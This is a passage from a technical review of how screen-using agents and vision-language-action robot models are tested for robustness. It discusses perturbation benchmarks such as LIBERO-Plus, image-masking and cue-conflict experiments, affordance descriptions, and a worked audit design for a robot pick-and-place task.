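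The researchers conclude that perception isn't the main thing limiting the agents. Their questions don't quite establish this, because a model can tell that two blocks are connected without knowing exactly where a third would snap into place. Asking it to pick the right drop point from several marked ones would be closer to the actual task. Some of the difficulty also came from not knowing how the program works, since giving GPT-5 a few rules about how to drag blocks raised its success rate to 31.7%.

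### Do laboratory images predict clicking errors?

One objection to psychophysical audits is that striped patches and rotated letters have little to do with real software. A button has a label, a familiar shape and a usual position, so an agent can often find it even if one cue is weak. Many agents have also trained on millions of screenshots. The small effects of blur in RealGUINoise and of smaller text in GUI-Perturbed are consistent with this objection.

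Other results suggest that the laboratory tests are relevant. Agents that rely on screenshots do worse when the screen is cluttered or tightly spaced, much as extra items make visual search harder. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, lists clicks on neighbouring buttons and wrong cells among the typical errors of such agents, especially in dense documents. But similar errors can have different causes, so a laboratory score may not predict how often an agent will make them.

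As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the same models on both laboratory images and matching changes to an interface. Some models appear in both kinds of research. For example, *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* measured contrast thresholds for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the same model followed 86.9% of the direct instructions in GUI-Perturbed. But GUI-Perturbed didn't vary contrast in steps, so the two results can't be compared. Wasif and colleagues collected 50,420 judgements of individual characters from commercial chat products, but no clicks.

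A study could settle the question by testing each visual property in three forms. For contrast, the model would identify a pale letter on a plain background, read a pale label in a cropped piece of an interface, and click the button with that label on a full page. All three forms would use the same pixel sizes and contrast steps, and each would give a threshold.

The study would need to test at least two properties, such as contrast and spacing, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. The useful result would be that the laboratory threshold for contrast predicts errors on pale buttons better than errors on crowded ones, and the threshold for spacing does the opposite. The study would also need many models, because a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant with ten models and 0.44 with 20.

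If the laboratory threshold predicted how well models read labels but not how well they clicked, the remaining errors would probably come from aiming or planning. If it predicted neither, auditors of screen agents could skip the laboratory images and vary the pages instead.

A correlation still wouldn't show that poor contrast vision causes the missed clicks. To test this, researchers could train a model on the laboratory task and check whether its clicks on pale buttons improve. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since training can fail for other reasons. When Wang and colleagues gave UI-TARS light additional training on altered web pages, its average accuracy fell, even on the kinds of alteration it had trained on.

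## Testing robots guided by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction into movements. Most published VLA scores count finished tasks, which doesn't show whether the model found the object or repeated a learned path.

### From camera images to movement

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the VLA receives two or three camera images and an instruction such as "place the bread on the plate". One camera usually views the whole table, and another may sit on the robot's wrist. The VLA outputs a chunk of movements, each a short list of numbers that specify how to shift and turn the gripper and whether to close it. The robot moves, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

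Inside the VLA, a VLM processes the images and the instruction, as Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, explain. In some VLAs, including the open model OpenVLA, the same network then generates movements as tokens, much as it would generate words. Others pass the VLM's internal vectors to a second network called an action expert. The models π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, work this way. Their action expert learns from blends of a demonstrated chunk of movements A and random noise ε:

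τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is all noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The expert learns which direction leads from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot runs, the expert starts from new noise and follows those directions in small steps until it has a usable chunk.

*DeepInsight II* (2026) points out that, unlike when a VLM is tested on single questions, a VLA's later images depend on its earlier movements. One small error can put the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, and the errors then build up. A failed task is therefore weak evidence of what the model saw at the start.

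### Success without finding the object

VLAs learn from recordings of successful attempts. If a task involves a bowl that is in nearly the same place in every recording, a VLA can succeed by recognising the task and repeating the usual path. It will score as well as a model that locates the bowl, as long as the bowl stays near that place during testing.

LIBERO, a popular benchmark of simulated tasks, has four suites of ten tasks. A full run makes 50 attempts at each task, or 2,000 in total. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a network with 90 million parameters and no language encoder. It scored at or near the best reported results on LIBERO, so a high score doesn't require understanding the instruction. They also found that most reported gains on LIBERO are not provably significant. At 97% success, the standard error over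 2,000 attempts is about 0.4 percentage points, so many gaps between leading models could be due to chance. On CALVIN, another benchmark, randomising the positions of the blocks within the range used in training lowered the success rate of every model they tested.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for learned paths inside the models. They trained π0.5 to control a real robot arm, recorded the action expert's internal values during one task, and inserted them into the expert during another. The arm carried out the recorded task in all 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. It never did so without the inserted values. When they moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when there was nothing there to grasp.

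The inserted values therefore encode a fixed place rather than the toy's current position. But every controller has to convert what it sees into coordinates at some point, and without the inserted values the same model followed the moved object. The experiment shows where a learned path could be stored, but finding out whether a particular VLA relies on one requires testing its behaviour.

### Black images, added objects and moved targets

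*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates for five of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also uses a wrist camera, and the third row shows results for the same model without that camera.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Objects added or moved |
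|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some moved the camera up to 75 degrees around the scene or doubled its distance. The benchmark sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty by how often four reference models succeeded, not by the size of the change. An auditor who wants a threshold therefore has to use the size of each change in degrees or centimetres.

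The last column combines two changes that had very different effects. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA. Moving or turning the target lowered success considerably.

The researchers also replaced camera images with black ones. Success fell to nearly zero when they did this for every camera. When they did it only for the overview camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

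The VLAs seem to use camera images largely to recognise the scene and follow the arm, while relying on training for the target's position. They failed when the images were black, so they were not just replaying a fixed path. They also failed when the target was in a new position, although a model that located the target and reached for it should have coped with this change. Fei and colleagues interpret the results the same way.

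Two details weaken this conclusion. A moved or turned target requires a reach that the model may never have practised, so it could see the target and still fail to grasp it. Recording where the gripper first closes would separate the two cases, because a model relying on memory would close it at the old position, while one having trouble with the grasp would close it next to the target. The model also probably relies on position only partly. If half of the altered layouts involved a move and the added objects did no harm, π0 would still have succeeded on about 47% of the moved targets, although some moves may have been small enough for the old path to work.

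Black images are also unlike anything in training, so a gentler test would keep giving the model the first image from each camera. A model that still succeeds can do the task from its initial view of the scene, without visual feedback on its movements.

### Lighting and image noise

Fei and colleagues attribute the small effect of lighting on some models to the wrist camera, whose close-up view changes less than the overview. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT support this, since the one with a wrist camera lost 11 points under changed lighting and the one without lost 27. But OpenVLA, which also has no wrist camera, lost 72 points, so other differences between the models must matter too.

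Guo and colleagues tested π0 on LIBERO with 17 kinds of disturbance and then trained a version to resist them. The table covers the disturbances that affected the images.

| Disturbance | π0 | After robustness training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Changed lighting | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1% | 94.2% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 92.7% |
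| Rotated image | 73.3% | 94.4% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 69.5% |
| Random noise | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |

Dead pixels reduced performance the most, but training reversed nearly all of the loss, so the corrupted images must still have contained enough information for the task. A failure under noise is therefore weak evidence that the noise hid the target.

Changing the lighting lowered π0's success rate by less than two points here and by about 15 in LIBERO-Plus. The two studies changed the lighting in different ways, and neither result means much without a measure of how strong the change was.

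Guo and colleagues conclude that VLAs are more fragile to errors in their movements than to errors in their images. They compared the two at the same percentage of the maximum allowed value. π0 fell to 52.4% success when movement noise reached 2.5% of that maximum and failed completely at 5%. But an error of 5% of a pixel's range and an error of 5% of a motor command's range are not equally severe, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of error VLAs handle worse.

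Their tests on a real arm show that a model can score perfectly without disturbances and still fail often with them. On one task, π0 succeeded every time without disturbances, whether it had learned from 25, 50 or 100 demonstrations. With disturbances, its success rates were 37.5%, 60% and 65%, respectively.

### Painting over parts of the image

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the image VLAs need. They edited each camera image before the model received it, but left the simulated objects in place. They covered the target, the gripper, the whole robot or the background with the surrounding colour, solid black or a coarse mosaic.

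The table shows the drop in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over LIBERO's four suites. With unedited images, the average success rate was 86.6% for π0.5, 69.5% for OpenVLA and 96.2% for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Covered area | Fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Surrounding colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| | Black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| | Mosaic | 29.2 | 13.9 | 18.5 |
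| Gripper | Surrounding colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| | Black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| | Mosaic | 12.5 | 34.5 | −0.4 |
| Whole robot | Surrounding colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| | Black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
| | Mosaic | 18.6 | 66.9 | 4.2 |
| Background | Black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| | Mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT depended most on the target, and OpenVLA on the robot. OpenVLA has only the overview camera, so hiding the robot may leave it unable to tell where its own arm is.

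The fill colour matters about as much as the area covered. Covering the gripper with the surrounding colour lowered π0.5's score by 53 points, but covering it with black lowered the score by only 7. A black gripper-shaped patch still shows where the gripper is, so π0.5 apparently relies more on the gripper's position than on its appearance.

Other results suggest that the patch itself can disrupt a model. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA succeeded in 70% of attempts with unedited images, 72% with the gripper blacked out and 3.7% with the gripper turned into a mosaic. The mosaic keeps more of the gripper's appearance than solid black does, so lost information can't explain why it did so much more harm. It probably disrupted the model because it was unfamiliar. The surrounding-colour patches might have done the same, in which case the first row for each area overstates how much the models need what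 the patches covered.

If a patch of the same shape and fill does no harm over a bare piece of table, the drop comes from losing the target. Shi and colleagues' protocol doesn't include this control, and their background patches are too large to replace it. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), which studies how mirrors affect robots, applies the same idea by replacing the mirror with a plain panel of the same shape. This separates the effect of reflections from that of an added object. In a simulator, researchers can also leave the target out of the image but keep it in the physics, so that no patch is needed.

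Success with the target hidden is easier to interpret than failure, because the unfamiliar patch covering the target could explain a failure but not a success. X-VLA, a fourth model, succeeded in 94.2% of attempts on LIBERO-Object with the target painted out in the surrounding colour, compared with 98.6% normally. It must have learned the target's position in training or inferred it from the rest of the scene. But on the longer tasks of LIBERO-10, the same edit reduced its success from 96.0% to 46.4%.

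### When a visual cue competes with the instruction

A VLA can also infer its task from the image rather than the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success rate on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instructions had always asked for the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the task from training.

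These models make some use of language. Grant and colleagues found that a blank instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 100% to 96% on LIBERO-Object, but from 98% to 12% on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't show which of the ten tasks to do. Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on the long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that 12%. The 12% figure is more plausible, since guessing among ten tasks would succeed about 10% of the time. Even a model that needs the instruction may use it crudely. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 attempts.

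Gerigk and colleagues tested this competition with a cue-conflict experiment. During training, each of two tasks always came with its own visual cue. In one experiment on a real robot, the instruction to place a cup on the left always came with a purple cup, and the instruction to place it on the right always came with a green one. In the test, they paired each instruction with the other task's cue and recorded whether the robot did the instructed task, attempted the one that matched the cue, or did neither.

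| Cue | Model | Success, usual pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Followed the cue | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulated) | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| | π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real) | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% | 22.5% |
| | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Cup colour and a blue towel (real) | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
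| | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

SmolVLA is a small open model, and SmolVLA-V1 is a version that uses an older VLM. With the towel in the background, both did every task correctly on the usual pairs. On the crossed pairs, one followed the instruction about half the time and the other never did. The training data alone therefore don't determine whether a model takes the shortcut.

The last column matters because a shortcut rate of zero doesn't mean that the model followed the instruction. SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, but it also failed 90% of the crossed tasks. Third-object answers matter for the same reason in other cue-conflict tests.

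A model that follows the cue has learned a rule that fits its training data. The cue and the instruction always agreed in training, so both rules worked equally well, and nothing in the data showed which one the designer intended. The obvious remedy is to vary the cue in the demonstrations, but that requires new recordings. Gerigk and colleagues instead added a classifier during training that predicts the task from the visual tokens, and trained the visual part of the model to make this prediction harder. For π0, success on crossed camera angles rose from 0% to 48%, and the model stopped following the cue. A probe could identify the task from the image afterwards, so the model still encoded this information but no longer relied on it. The method is not fully dependable, since π0.5 still followed the cue about 90% of the time after one of three training runs.

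### Describing what a scene allows

Before moving, a robot needs to know which actions a scene makes possible. Psychologists call these the scene's affordances. A low wall affords sitting, and a gap between two tables affords walking through. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 VLMs and 2,043 people described 40 new photographs. Its 15 tasks covered general knowledge, affordances, sensory experiences, emotional responses and predictions. The three affordance tasks were to list possible actions, guide a blind person through the scene and say where one could sit.

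Many of these questions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how far a model's descriptions were from people's. Language-processing software turned each description into a vector, and their score is

HCD = (d − LB) ÷ (UB − LB)

Here d is the typical distance between the model's descriptions and people's. The lower bound, LB, is how far one person's description is from the average of other people's descriptions of the same photograph. The upper bound, UB, is close to the largest distance between people's descriptions of different photographs. If LB is 0.3, UB is 0.8 and d is 0.4, the model's score is 0.2. A score of 0 means that the model is as close to people as they are to each other, and a score of 1 means that its descriptions are about as far from people's as people's descriptions of different photographs can be from each other.

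Affordance descriptions scored about 0.18 higher than the average of the other four groups. Sensory descriptions were almost as far from people's when models and people received the same questions, but better prompts brought them closer. Neither better prompts nor newer models detectably improved the affordance descriptions.

Poor vision doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When the researchers replaced the photographs with detailed written descriptions of the layout, the average score of six models on the walking and sitting tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.22. People given the same text scored 0.11. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that captions rarely mention what everyone knows, such as that a bench is for sitting.

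The score measures similarity rather than correctness, so a model that suggests a safe but unusual place to sit scores worse than one that repeats the popular choice. The models were also general VLMs, the newest from 2025, and none controlled a robot. A VLA may be able to grasp a handle but not describe what it is for, while the reverse may be true of a VLM.

### A worked audit of one pick-and-place task

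Suppose a robot with two cameras has learned to put either a red cup or a green cup on a tray, from 50 demonstrations of each. In every demonstration, both cups were on the table, the red one on the left and the green one on the right. The auditor runs 50 attempts in each of six conditions, 25 for each cup.

| Condition | Change |
|---|---|
| Familiar | None |
| Swapped | The cups trade places |
| New place | The requested cup is 12 cm from its usual place, which is empty |
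| Cup hidden | A patch in the table's colour covers the requested cup in both camera images |
| Table patch | The same patch covers bare table |
| Frozen | Both cameras keep sending their first image |

The swapped condition avoids the main problem with moved targets, because the robot has already practised reaching for both places. In every attempt, the auditor also records where the gripper first closes, much as Gerigk and colleagues did to detect shortcuts. Running the conditions in random order keeps changes in daylight or in the robot's calibration from affecting only one of them.

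At two minutes per attempt, the 300 attempts take ten hours. If the robot succeeds in 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. A drop from 90% to 70% between two conditions would be about 2.6 standard errors, but a drop to 80% would be only 1.4, so 50 attempts per condition can detect large effects but may miss moderate ones. Fifty attempts also can't establish that a robot is safe, because even 50 consecutive successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 consecutive successes.

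| Result | Likeliest meaning |
|---|---|
| About 50% in the familiar condition, always with the same cup | The instruction has no effect |
| Familiar high; swapped low, with the gripper closing on the wrong cup | The instruction selects a learned position |
| Familiar and swapped high; new place low, with the gripper closing at the empty spot | The model uses colour to choose between two learned positions |
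| Familiar and swapped high; new place low, with the gripper closing beside the cup | The model finds the cup but can't manage an unpractised reach |
| Familiar, swapped and new place high; cup hidden low; table patch high | The model finds the cup by seeing it |
| Cup hidden and table patch both low | The patch disrupts the model, so the hidden cup shows nothing |
| Frozen high | The model can finish the task after one look |

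Suppose the robot succeeds in 46 attempts with the cups in their familiar positions but only five with the cups swapped, and in 43 of the 45 failures with swapped cups, the gripper closes on the wrong cup. The robot is going to the positions it learned, so a better camera won't help. Training it on new demonstrations with the cups in many different places might help, and the auditor should then repeat the test with positions that weren't in those demonstrations.

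The repeat should include all six conditions, because varied training helps more in some than in others. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose.
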